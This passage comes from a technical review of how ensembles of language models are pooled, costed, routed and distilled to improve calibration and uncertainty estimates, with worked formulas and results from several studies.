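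$$\min\{1,\;w_1p_1+w_2p_2\},\qquad w_1,w_2\ge 0$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of "yes". The learned log-odds rule applies such weights to the log-odds. Peng and colleagues fitted the weights on about half of each group's questions and tested them on the rest.

| Rule | Groups in which some pair matched or beat the best model | Pairs that matched or beat the best model | Pairs at least as good as both members |
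|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pool | 11 of 16 | 28% | 96% |
| Learned log-odds pool | 8 of 16 | 7% | 91% |
| Simple mean | 8 of 16 | 6% | 66% |
| Mean of log-odds | 8 of 16 | 5% | 61% |

The group counts overstate what a developer could expect, because a group of 18 offers up to 136 pairs and the best one is picked after the test scores are known. The share of all pairs that beat the strongest model is a better guide. By that measure, learned weights help a great deal, but a pair of weaker models still loses to the strongest model about seven times in ten. Adding more forecasters helped little. The learned linear pool succeeded in 12 groups with three forecasters and in 11 with either four or five.

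Some of the gain may come from recalibration. The weights need not sum to one, so the rule can lower every forecast. If two models both assign a probability of 0.6 to events that happen 45% of the time, weights of 0.375 each correct the error even though the models agree. This may also be why the linear rule beats the log-odds rule, which can only move both "yes" and "no" forecasts towards or away from 0.5. In a control experiment by Peng and colleagues, recalibrating individual models did not generally explain the improvement.

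The results by subject leave some doubt, however. On finance questions, 98% of learned linear pairs had an ECE at least as good as the best model's, but the best models there had Brier scores of 0.210 to 0.247, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. A learned rule could beat the ECE of such a forecaster with little more than a good estimate of how often the answer is "yes". The main experiments also split the data by subquestion, so two related subquestions, such as rain in both of two cities and rain in only the first, could fall on opposite sides of the split, which would make the learned rules look better than they are.

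### Taking the lower of two estimates

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tried a rule without fitted weights. The rule, mentioned earlier, takes the lower of a model's two estimates of the chance that a coding task will succeed, one made before the work and one after. The full results for GPT-5.2-Codex show what it does:

| Estimate | AUROC | Average overconfidence | ECE | Brier score |
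|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| After the work | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Average of the two | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Lower of the two | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Higher of the two | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Taking the lower estimate improves calibration but not the ranking of tasks. It can only reduce confidence, and the agent succeeded on just 35% of tasks, so almost any reduction would have helped. For Gemini 3 Pro, which was close to certain on most tasks, this rule lowered ECE only from 0.66 to 0.65. For all three models in the study, a single reviewer told to search for bugs had a lower ECE than any combination.

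A constant estimate of 35% for every task would have had a Brier score of 0.23, better than every row of the table. Recalibration gets most of the way to that score. Platt scaling fits a multiplier and an offset for the log-odds. It gave GPT-5.2-Codex an ECE of 0.01 when applied to the single estimate made after the work. The paper mentions no separate test tasks for this fit, so that figure is probably optimistic. The offset matters because the average estimate after the work was 73%, and a temperature alone can lower such an estimate towards 50% but never to 35%.

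If someone is going to recalibrate anyway, the higher estimate might be the better starting point, because it ranks the tasks best. But with 100 tasks, the confidence intervals for these AUROCs extend about 0.12 in each direction, so the difference between 0.57 and 0.68 could be due to chance.

### How many labels each rule needs

Every learned rule uses questions with known answers that the members have not trained on. The table lists how many such questions the studies used, which is a rough guide to how many are enough.

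| What the labels set | Numbers fitted | Labelled questions | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature for the pool | 1 | 50 to 500 | Rahaman and Thiery |
| Weights for two to five forecasters | 2 to 5 | about 500 to 1,500 | Peng and colleagues |
| Weights for four types of network | 4 | 5,000 | Wu and Gales |
| Temperatures for six confidence ranges | 6 | 5,000 | Wu and Gales |
| The chance of "true" for each pattern of five answers | 32 | about 6,700 | Turkmen and colleagues |
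| A network that judges agreement | many | 3,200 | Kallem |

Fifty labels are enough to improve a badly calibrated pool, but the result depends on which labels are drawn. For Rahaman and Thiery's classifiers on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, 50 labels cut the pool's ECE from 0.139 to an average of 0.049, with a standard deviation of 0.029 between label sets. With 300 labels on CIFAR-100, the standard deviation was 0.005. Sampling error explains much of this variation, because no fitted rule can match confidence to accuracy more closely than the labels measure accuracy. If a pool is right on 70% of questions, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 6.5 percentage points with 50 labels, 2.6 with 300 and 1.4 with 1,000.

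Holding back labelled questions for calibration also leaves less training data for any members still in training. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that holding back 1% to 5% of the data usually worked best. This conflict does not arise for finished language models, where the harder problem is finding labelled questions that resemble the ones users will ask.

A fitted temperature is also specific to one ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the ECE of Rahaman and Thiery's unscaled ensemble rose from 0.073 with one member to 0.124 with four and 0.139 with 15, as averaging made its predictions less confident. A temperature fitted for four members would therefore be slightly wrong for 15, and anyone who adds, drops or replaces a member has to fit it again. They can reuse the old labels if the new member was not trained on them.

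## What an ensemble costs to run

Each member of an ensemble has to answer every question, so ten members take about ten times as much computation as one. The ensemble's other requirements depend on what varies between its members. In this table, $K$ is the number of members, and one pass means generating one complete answer.

| What varies | Passes per question | Weights in memory | Training runs | Delay if the members run in parallel |
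|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | $K$, plus one to write them | One model | None | Writing the paraphrases, then the slowest answer |
| Example orders | $K$ | One model | None | The slowest answer |
| Adapters | $K$ | One model and $K$ small adapters | $K$ fine-tuning runs | The slowest answer |
| Separate models | $K$, of unequal cost | $K$ models | $K$ full runs, or none if the models already exist | The slowest model |

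Ten LLaMA-13b adapters and their base model take up about 25.3 GB, while ten separate LLaMA-13b models take up 250 GB. Learning a distribution over one adapter requires fewer training runs than training several adapters, but it doesn't reduce the number of forward passes. Distillation reduces the forward passes to one by training a single student model to imitate the ensemble.

Running members in parallel does not remove the delay entirely, because the ensemble has to wait for its slowest member. If one answer in ten takes longer than a minute, the chance that at least one of ten members takes that long is 65%.

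### What the members can share

Users who run a model on their own hardware can process several ensemble members' inputs together in a batch. Ten members then take less than ten times as long as one, but they still require ten times as many calculations, and each needs its own working memory.

Ensemble members can share some computation if their prompts start with the same text. As a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token, called key and value states, and uses them to process later tokens. OpenAI's service stores these states and reuses them when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens, according to the company's guide to prompt caching. The match must be exact because each token's states depend on all the tokens before it. Anthropic likewise states that, with its Claude models, a change anywhere in the shared beginning (the prefix) means recomputing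 everything after it. OpenAI also sets a minimum prefix length, so caching doesn't help with short prompts.

Paraphrases therefore share very little. The two wordings of the Balfour question, which begin "Who was" and "Who succeeded", share only their first word and any instructions that come before the question. Reordered examples share little more. Two random orders of eight examples start with the same example one time in eight, and on average they share only 0.15 of an example before they diverge. Repeated samples of one prompt could reuse all of it, but they also disagree the least.

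*Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) gives a formula for the input of an ensemble that scores each document with four different sets of worked examples. Compared with one call that has no examples, the number of input tokens grows by a factor of

$$4\left(1+\frac{T_{\text{examples}}}{T_{\text{instructions}}+T_{\text{document}}}\right)$$

where each $T$ is a number of tokens. With 400 tokens of examples, the factor is 5.6 if the instructions and document come to 1,000 tokens, and 4.16 if they come to 10,000. The formula counts tokens without caching. If the prompt put the document before the examples, the four calls could share it.

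### The bill for 1,000 questions

Suppose a user asks a model ten paraphrases of each of 1,000 questions. Every prompt has 300 tokens, and every answer, including its reasoning, has 4,000. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed the prices below per million tokens, which give the costs shown. Batch processing halves the cost of requests that can wait.

| Model | Price of input / output | One answer per question | Ten paraphrases | Ten paraphrases, batch price |
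|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $81 | $812 | $406 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $41 | $406 | $203 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $2 | $20 | $10 |

If Haiku writes the paraphrases, at 100 tokens each, that adds about 53 cents. In September 2026, OpenAI's list prices for GPT-6 Sol were the same as Anthropic's for Sonnet 5.5, so the ensemble would cost the same with either model if the answers were equally long.

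Caching would hardly change these totals, because input accounts for only $12 of the $812 for Opus and every member has to generate its own reasoning.

The result is very different for long documents and short answers. Suppose each question comes with a 20,000-token document, and each paraphrase and each answer has 100 tokens. Ten paraphrases per question would cost $824 on Opus without caching. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store a prefix for five minutes and, for Opus 5.5, 0.05 times the input price to read it back. If the document comes before the paraphrase, caching cuts the cost to $160, about twice the $82 for a single uncached answer per question. The first request has to store the document before the others can read it, so Anthropic may charge the full price for all ten requests if they are sent at the same instant.

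### Diminishing returns

The first few extra members give most of the benefit. Suppose the members are exchangeable, meaning that they all come from the same random procedure, such as drawing paraphrases, so that none has a better expected score than the rest. On one question, let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of the probability that such members give the correct answer. The linear pool of $K$ members gives it a probability $\bar p_K$, which also has mean $\mu$ but only has variance $\sigma^2/K$. Expanding the logarithm around $\mu$ gives

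$$-\log\bar p_K\approx-\log\mu-\frac{\bar p_K-\mu}{\mu}+\frac{(\bar p_K-\mu)^2}{2\mu^2}$$

Averaged over random draws of the members, the middle term is zero, and the expected log loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log\bar p_K]\approx-\log\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2}\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

Lobacheva and colleagues prove that the error in this approximation shrinks as $1/K^2$. Going from one member to $K$ therefore lowers the loss by $\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2}\left(1-\frac1K\right)$, compared with $\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2}$ for an unlimited ensemble. The ratio is $1-1/K$, so two members give half of the possible gain, five give 80% and ten give 90%. This rule is exact for the Brier score but does not apply to ECE, which can rise as members are added.

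In the Opus example, adding the second paraphrase costs $81 and provides 50% of the gain, while adding the sixth through tenth costs $406 in total and provides 10% of it.

The rule is less exact for the log loss of nearly certain members. If each member assigns the correct answer a probability of either 0.95 or 0.05, with equal chance, two members still give 50% of the gain, but five give 86% and ten give 94%. Lobacheva and colleagues found that the loss of their image classifiers instead fell slightly more slowly than $1/K$. They could still predict the loss of large ensembles from small ones, using only six trained networks, with errors 10 to 100 times smaller than the loss.

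Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use the rule in reverse, doubling the spread of two members to estimate the spread of an unlimited ensemble. Anyone with access to token probabilities can do the same on a few hundred questions before running ten members. If twice the spread is still tiny, more members of that kind are not worth adding.

Errors that the members share limit the total gain from an ensemble. These errors are part of the $-\log\mu$ term in the formula above, which adding members does not reduce. If a model gives the right answer an average probability of 0.05 over all wordings of a question, even an unlimited ensemble of paraphrases has a loss of 3.0 on that question.

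The correlation $\rho$ between members' errors determines how much adding members helps. An ensemble of $K$ members removes a share $(1-\rho)(1-1/K)$ of the members' error variance, which approaches $1-\rho$ as $K$ grows. At a correlation of 0.9, roughly what Fortuna and Bertalanič measured for repeated answers from one model, ten members remove 9% and infinitely many remove 10%. At 0.6, roughly their figure for different models, two members already remove 20%. A second model of similar quality therefore reduces error variance more than any number of further answers from the first.

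### One larger model instead

The money spent running an ensemble could instead go to a larger model, though research on image classifiers first suggested that this might be the worse choice. Lobacheva and colleagues reported in 2020 that several medium-sized networks often had a lower log loss than one large network with the same total number of parameters, even after temperature scaling. They called this the memory split advantage. The best split usually had far more than one network. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite Abe and colleagues (2022) for the contrary view that a larger single model can match an ensemble.

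Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compare an ensemble of language models with a single model in two ways. For an ensemble of two models with a billion parameters each, the single model in the first comparison has two billion parameters and the same training data, and it takes about as much computation to train and run as the pair. The second comparison matches training compute, divided in the most efficient way between size and data, which gives a single model with 1.41 billion parameters trained on 1.41 times as much text. This model is harder to outperform, and running the pair takes about 41% more computation per token than running it.

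The first comparison has a simple form. Let a member with $N$ parameters have a loss that falls with size as $aN^{-\alpha}$, and let $cN^{-\gamma}$ be the spread of an unlimited ensemble. Pooling $S$ members gains $(1-1/S)\,cN^{-\gamma}$, while a single model $S$ times as large gains $a(1-S^{-\alpha})N^{-\alpha}$. Because $\gamma$ is smaller than $\alpha$ in their measurements, the gain from pooling shrinks more slowly and eventually becomes the larger one, when members exceed

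$$N^{\star}=\left[\frac{a\,(1-S^{-\alpha})}{c\,(1-1/S)}\right]^{1/(\alpha-\gamma)}$$

In their measurements, most ensembles of two or three models still had a higher loss than the larger single model, though the gap generally narrowed with size. The predicted crossover for pairs is between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member for the Pythia models with equal data, and between 20 billion and 750 billion for DataDecide models trained on the C4 data with equal training compute. These ranges allow only for uncertainty about the irreducible loss. Because of the exponent $1/(\alpha-\gamma)$, a 10% error in the bracket changes $N^{\star}$ almost sevenfold if $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ differ by 0.05. I trust the direction of the trend but not the crossover sizes.

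In one measured case, whether an ensemble beat a single model depended on which single model it was compared with. A pair of 371-million-parameter DataDecide models had a loss of 0.5594 per byte. The pair beat a 759-million-parameter model trained on the same data, which had a loss of 0.5650, but tied with a 598-million-parameter model trained on more data with the same compute. None of the single models had a training schedule designed for its compute budget. Ensembles did better on specialised text such as chess games, sheet music and formal proofs, where spread can be several times higher and many ensembles beat the single model.

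The results above concern next-token loss, mostly in base models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that larger models also did better among preference-tuned models. In each of their three families, the larger model had about seven to nine times as many parameters as the smaller one, its ECE was 35% to 42% lower, and its accuracy was 10 to 16 points higher. In the experiment by Dhar and colleagues, averaging five example orders cut ECE by about a sixth and barely changed accuracy. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but someone choosing between asking a small model several times and asking a much larger model once should probably start with the larger one.

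At commercial prices, ten answers from Haiku 5.5 cost a quarter as much as one from Opus 5.5, so replacing a large model with an ensemble of small ones can save money if the small models are good enough for the task.

### Asking more members only when needed

A cascade can cut costs by using a larger model for only some questions. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025), a small model answers first, and its confidence determines whether the question goes to a larger model. A survey, *Ensemble Learning for Large Language Models in Text and Code Generation* (2025), reports one cascade that compared several reasoning paths from a weaker model and used a stronger one when the paths were inconsistent. This cascade matched GPT-4 on reasoning tasks at about half the cost. Its calls run one after another, so difficult questions take longer.

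An ensemble can also call its other members only when the first has low confidence in its answer. With ten members, a question then takes $1+9q$ calls on average, where $q$ is the share of questions sent to the other nine. If $q=0.3$, the Opus bill falls from $812 to about $300.

In a cascade, a confidently wrong first answer never triggers the other members. If a cascade built on the final Tülu 3 model accepted every answer with a confidence of 0.95 or more, it would skip the ensemble on about 28% of questions and make about a quarter fewer calls, but the other members would check none of the 852 confident errors that Huang and colleagues counted. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models is most informative for consistent answers like these, so the cascade would make its extra calls where they reveal less.

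Urso, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference*, avoid relying on a first answer. Their router, PISA-E, picks the members from the prompt alone. It compares the prompt with clusters of earlier prompts and predicts each model's chance of a correct answer. It then ranks the models by predicted success and cost, considers the top one, three, five and so on up to eleven, and chooses the set $E$ with the highest value of

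$$\alpha\,\hat p_E+(1-\alpha)\bigl(1-C_E\bigr)$$

Here $\hat p_E$ is the predicted chance that a majority of the set is right, $C_E$ is its cost as a share of the most expensive possible set, and $\alpha$ (unrelated to the exponent above) is the weight the user puts on quality. Suppose three models have predicted chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and each costs 0.1. The best model alone has $\hat p_E=0.80$ and all three together have 0.83, so the router queries all three only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.88.

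On four benchmarks, at selected settings, PISA-E scored higher than the strongest competing ensemble method and cost about 36% less. On types of task that were not in its training data, it cost about 25% less. Both comparisons are with other ensembles, not with a single model, and they measure answer quality rather than calibration.

The router also treats members' errors as independent, which overstates the value of extra members. If five independent members were each right 80% of the time, their majority vote would be correct on 94% of questions. At the correlation of about 0.45 that Turkmen and colleagues measured between developers, majority-vote accuracy cannot exceed 89.5%, however many members vote.

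A compromise that takes fewer calls is to ask two models from different developers every question and call on the other members only when those two disagree. If they disagree on 30% of questions and eight more members then answer, the average is 4.4 calls per question. A confident error by the first model triggers the rest of the ensemble unless the second model makes the same error, which would happen often at the rates of agreement that Kim and colleagues found.

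Selective use also produces two kinds of confidence score, one from one or two members and one from the full pool. A single temperature fitted to both could leave scores overconfident on easy questions and underconfident on hard ones, so each route needs its own temperature, fitted on its own labelled questions.

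## Training one model to reproduce an ensemble's uncertainty

Distillation moves most of an ensemble's computation from answering questions to training. The developer runs the ensemble once on a set of training questions, stores its predictions, and trains a single model, the student, to reproduce them with one forward pass.

### Learning only the average

In ordinary distillation, the student learns the pooled prediction. If the linear pool on a question is $\bar p$ and the student's distribution is $q$, training minimises

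$$-\sum_y \bar p(y)\log q(y)=H(\bar p)+D(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(\bar p)$ does not depend on the student, so the loss is lowest when $q$ equals $\bar p$. A student that reached this minimum would have the same accuracy, ECE and log loss as the ensemble. The loss can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

A student trained on the members' average prediction cannot learn how much the members disagreed. Two members that predict 0.60 and 0.40 have the same average, 0.50, as two that predict 0.99 and 0.01, so both ensembles give the student the same target. The student is enough for someone who only wants calibrated probabilities, but it cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

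### Learning the members' distribution

In 2020 Malinin and colleagues proposed distribution distillation, in which the student predicts how the members' probabilities scatter. Its output is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. With one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ for each option $c$ and $\alpha_0=\sum_c\alpha_c$, its density is

$$\mathrm{Dir}(p\mid\alpha)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_c\Gamma(\alpha_c)}\prod_c p_c^{\alpha_c-1}$$

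where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The mean probability of option $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, and a larger $\alpha_0$ means that the members agree more closely. On a two-option question, parameters of (7, 3) and (70, 30) both have a mean of 0.70, but the standard deviation is 0.14 in one case and 0.05 in the other.

Training makes the members' actual predictions as likely as possible under the student's distribution. With weight $w_m$ for member $m$, the loss on one question is

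$$-\log\Gamma(\alpha_0)+\sum_c\log\Gamma(\alpha_c)-\sum_c(\alpha_c-1)\sum_m w_m\log p_m(c)$$

Two ensembles with the same average now give different targets. The table shows the best fit to four invented pairs of equally weighted members, with every parameter kept at 1 or above.

| Members' probabilities for A | Pool | Members' disagreement (bits) | Best-fitting parameters | Disagreement according to the student (bits) |
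|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | grow without limit | 0 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 12.5, 12.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.80, 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 1.3, 1.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1, 1 | 0.28 |

The rule comes from Nemani and colleagues, who compute each parameter as 1 plus a positive number. The most disagreement this can represent is 0.28 bits, when the distribution is uniform. Members that predict 0.99 and 0.01 would need parameters of about 0.24, which put most of the density near 0 and 1. The student therefore represents 0.64 of their 0.92 bits of disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty. Preference-tuned members are often nearly certain, so this limit would affect ensembles of them more than most other ensembles.

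The loss is also sensitive to tiny probabilities, because it averages logarithms. If one of two members lowers an option's probability from 0.001 to 0.000001, the pooled probability hardly changes, but the average log probability falls by 3.5.

### How closely students match their teachers

Nemani and colleagues call their version evidential distillation and first posted it in July 2025. One teacher was a Bayesian prompt ensemble, which averages Mistral 7B Instruct's predictions over weighted prompts. The other was Laplace-LoRA, with 10,000 random draws of the adapter. The students were adapters on the same Mistral model, trained on up to 10,000 texts per task. The table gives ECE for the teachers and both kinds of student.

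| Teacher | Task | Teacher | Student of the average | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt ensemble | Amazon reviews | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| Prompt ensemble | Film reviews (SST2) | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Prompt ensemble | YouTube comments | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.097 |
| Prompt ensemble | Yahoo question topics | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.042 |
| Laplace-LoRA | Average of the four | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

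Most students had a lower ECE than the prompt ensemble, whereas a perfect copy would have had the same ECE. Nemani and colleagues attribute the improvement to side effects of training, such as early stopping. They used the correct labels to choose when to stop, so the students benefited from information that did not come from the ensemble. The Dirichlet student did not have a consistently lower ECE than the simpler one.

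The Dirichlet student ran 11 to 36 times faster than the prompt ensemble. The ensemble had only about 10 to 20 prompts, so running fewer prompts can't explain all of the largest speed-up. On Amazon reviews, the teacher took 0.87 seconds per text and the student took 0.05. Labelling the 10,000 training reviews takes the teacher about 2.4 hours. Using the student saves that much time after roughly 10,600 new reviews, not counting the time needed to train it.

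Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2026), in *Dist²ill*, a method first posted in May 2025, distil the average of a Bayesian adapter. Their teacher was BLoB, the method that learns how much one adapter's weights may vary, on Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged 100 draws for the training targets. These are averages over six sets of commonsense, science and yes/no questions:

| Method | Passes per question | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Log loss |
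|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 1 | 85.1 | 0.121 | 0.73 |
| Separately trained adapters | 10 | 85.8 | 0.102 | 0.56 |
| BLoB, the teacher's method | 10 | 84.9 | 0.046 | 0.39 |
| BLoB with its average weights | 1 | 85.6 | 0.091 | 0.49 |
| Dist²ill student | 1 | 85.5 | 0.043 | 0.38 |

One pass of the student matches ten passes of its teacher. Using the average of BLoB's learned weights also takes one pass, but gives twice the student's ECE. Although Zhao and colleagues write that the student had the best ECE and log loss on all six tasks, their results show the best ECE on only three.

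Zhao and colleagues found that training directly on the teacher's probabilities could be unstable, so they began with the correct answers and shifted to the teacher's predictions over the first 1,000 of 10,000 steps. When they replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence with total variation distance, accuracy on the small WinoGrande set fell to 51%, about chance level for its two-option questions. Smaller training sets also gave worse ECE and log loss, so they doubled the four smallest by adding paraphrased questions.

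### Whether the disagreement survives

The reason to use a Dirichlet student is to capture disagreement among the ensemble's members, but the evidence that it does so is weaker. Nemani and colleagues distilled the prompt ensemble on Amazon reviews and tested the student on the other three kinds of text. The table gives average uncertainty in natural-log units, and a separate column shows the part due to disagreement.

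| Unfamiliar text | Teacher, total | Teacher, disagreement | Student, total | Student, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| YouTube comments | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Yahoo questions | 0.52 | 0.13 | 2.16 | 0.08 |

The student was better than its teacher at distinguishing unfamiliar text from Amazon reviews. Using total uncertainty to separate film reviews from Amazon reviews gave an AUROC of 0.82 for the student and 0.40 for the teacher. For YouTube comments, the AUROC was 0.96 for the student and 0.86 for the teacher. The student reached 1.00 on Yahoo questions, but that task has ten classes instead of two, which by itself raises the maximum possible entropy.

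The student is much worse at separating the sources of its uncertainty. Unfamiliar text should raise epistemic uncertainty, which disagreement measures, but on YouTube comments disagreement accounts for only 5% of the student's uncertainty, compared with about a third of the teacher's. A system that used the student and looked up facts only when disagreement was high would rarely look anything up.

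The regularisation results show that a student can be well calibrated without reproducing the ensemble's uncertainty well. With the Laplace teacher, pulling the student towards a uniform Dirichlet raised average ECE from 0.016 to 0.097. Fixing $\alpha_0$ at five times the number of classes gave the lowest ECE on SST2 (0.003) and on YouTube comments (0.018), though each result comes from a single run. But a student with a fixed $\alpha_0$ predicts nearly the same spread between members on every text, so it has learned almost nothing about when they disagree.

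### Small draft models in place of an ensemble

Another approach keeps several predictors but makes them small. Some systems already run a small "draft" model that proposes the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass, a technique known as speculative decoding. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use several drafts to estimate the large model's epistemic uncertainty. If $q_1,\dots,q_K$ are the drafts' predictions for a token, $\bar q$ is their average and $p_T$ is the large model's average prediction, their score is

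$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k D(q_k\,\|\,p_T)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k D(q_k\,\|\,\bar q)+D(\bar q\,\|\,p_T)$$

The right side adds the drafts' disagreement to the distance between their average and the large model.

That distance can be misleading. Suppose two drafts give a token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and the large model gives it 0.70. The score is 0.03 bits, all of it from disagreement between the drafts. If the large model instead gives the token 0.99, the score rises to 1.16 bits, even if the large model is right and the drafts are less accurate.

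Park and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the large model and approximated an ensemble with three copies of it that had random noise in their weights. They trained six drafts to imitate these copies and one more student to supply $p_T$. All the data came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The distilled drafts estimated the copies' disagreement with 38% less error than untrained drafts of the same size.

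They fitted a logistic regression on held-out answers to turn the scores into probabilities, then used the scores to detect wrong answers. Compute is reported relative to three passes of the 8B model.

| Method | Compute | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three noisy copies of the 8B model | 1.00 | 0.782 | 0.065 |
| Six untrained 3B drafts | 1.08 | 0.785 | 0.076 |
| Six distilled 3B drafts | 1.08 | 0.784 | 0.058 |
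| Six distilled 1B drafts | 0.58 | 0.778 | – |

Distillation did not improve the ranking of answers, and it improved ECE by less than two points. Park and colleagues also list the compute for the 3B drafts as 0.75, which leaves out the pass that supplies $p_T$. The 1B drafts do save compute, but the method still takes 1.75 times the compute of one ordinary pass, and a system that already runs one draft would have to add five.

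The drafts also had to learn from separate portions of the data. When they differed only in their random starting points, their disagreement nearly vanished, much as the predictions of adapters on one base model lose spread.

### Students of one model's own samples

Three methods train a student model to reproduce the variation between repeated answers from one model, rather than between answers from different ensemble members. The student therefore learns what that model is unsure of, but little about what it has learned wrongly.

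Zhao and colleagues sampled three written-out solutions per maths training question from Qwen3 models. They trained each model to write several candidate solutions in one response, and added a small network that assigns a probability to each solution. On MATH-500, the trained 8-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.081, compared with 0.095 for three separate samples and 0.043 for a hundred. Its responses averaged 1,058 tokens, versus 825 for one ordinary solution and 2,669 for three.

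Three samples per question give the student a crude target. In Zhao and colleagues' test on 10,000 maths problems, the frequencies of Qwen3-8B's answers had an ECE of 0.16 with three samples and 0.06 with ten. The student can do better than its noisy targets because training averages the noise over many similar questions. Ten samples per question would probably have given better targets.

In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) predict how much a language model's answers will vary before it has answered. They sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 training questions and converted each answer to a vector. They then trained a small network to predict the distribution of those vectors from the language model's internal state at the end of the question. A wide distribution means the model's answer is likely to be wrong. The table shows AUROC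 averaged over seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Score | Answers sampled per test question | TriviaQA | MMLU, without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of answers grouped by meaning | 32 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Scatter of the answer vectors (the teacher) | 32 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Distilled student | 0 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Classifier trained on correctness labels | 0 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The student matches its teacher on TriviaQA, but the teacher is a weak score. If labels are available, the simple classifier, which uses the same internal states, would do better. Students lost another 0.04 to 0.05 of AUROC on the dataset they had not trained on. The predicted distribution separated a model's own answer from a random answer to another question with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99, but it barely separated right answers from wrong ones (0.52 to 0.62), because it describes which answers the model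 tends to give.

In *Uncertainty Distillation* (March 2025), Hager, Mueller and colleagues taught a model to state its confidence in words. They drew 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions, merged equivalent answers and took each answer's share as the raw confidence. They then used isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, to map those shares to the observed accuracy. They sorted the corrected values into five bands, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and fine-tuned the model to add the matching phrase to its answer.

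The experiments used Ministral 8B and Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU and a set of questions about social situations. After training, the models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.55 for asking the untrained models how confident they were and 0.63 for grouping 20 sampled answers by meaning. However, accuracy averaged 62% after training, compared with 66% when the untrained models stated their confidence. Answers given with "very high confidence" were right 79% of the time on average, which is close to calibrated if that phrase means at least 80%.

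### Errors that pass to the student

A student trained only to imitate an ensemble cannot correct an error that all the members share. If every member gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95, the ordinary loss is lowest when the student does the same, and a Dirichlet student would also learn that the members agree. Zhao and colleagues similarly note that a student may not assign sensible probabilities to a question if its teacher never samples a valid solution to it. Their 8-billion-parameter student had an ECE of 0.28 on recent problems from the AIME, a hard American maths competition.

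Labelled data can be used to correct general overconfidence before the student learns it. Hager and colleagues recalibrate the answer shares before training on them. The same approach would suit an ensemble, with a temperature fitted to the pooled predictions on labelled questions and the student trained on the softened predictions. The student would then avoid learning the members' general overconfidence, but it would still learn the errors they share on particular questions.

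Zhao and colleagues tested the student on unfamiliar questions by training on OpenBookQA and testing on college chemistry and physics. The student's ECE averaged 0.15, the same as its teacher's and far below the single adapter's 0.35. But its accuracy was 40%, compared with 44% for the single adapter and 47% for an ensemble of separately trained adapters.

### Preference tuning after distillation

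No study appears to have preference-tuned a distilled student and then measured its calibration again. Some students started from instruction-tuned models, so that tuning came before distillation. Preference tuning after distillation is risky because a typical preference reward doesn't keep probabilities at the teacher's values, and Huang and colleagues found that confident errors increased at every later stage of the Tülu 3 recipe. Phillips and colleagues' student takes the internal states of one particular model as input, so any change to that model's weights would probably require new samples and a new student.

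Until someone tests whether a distilled model stays calibrated after further training, developers should make distillation the last training step. The test would take little compute. It would apply DPO to a Dist²ill student and compare the student's ECE on the same questions before and after. A second run could add a term to the DPO loss that trains the student to keep matching the teacher's predictions, to see whether that preserves the calibration.
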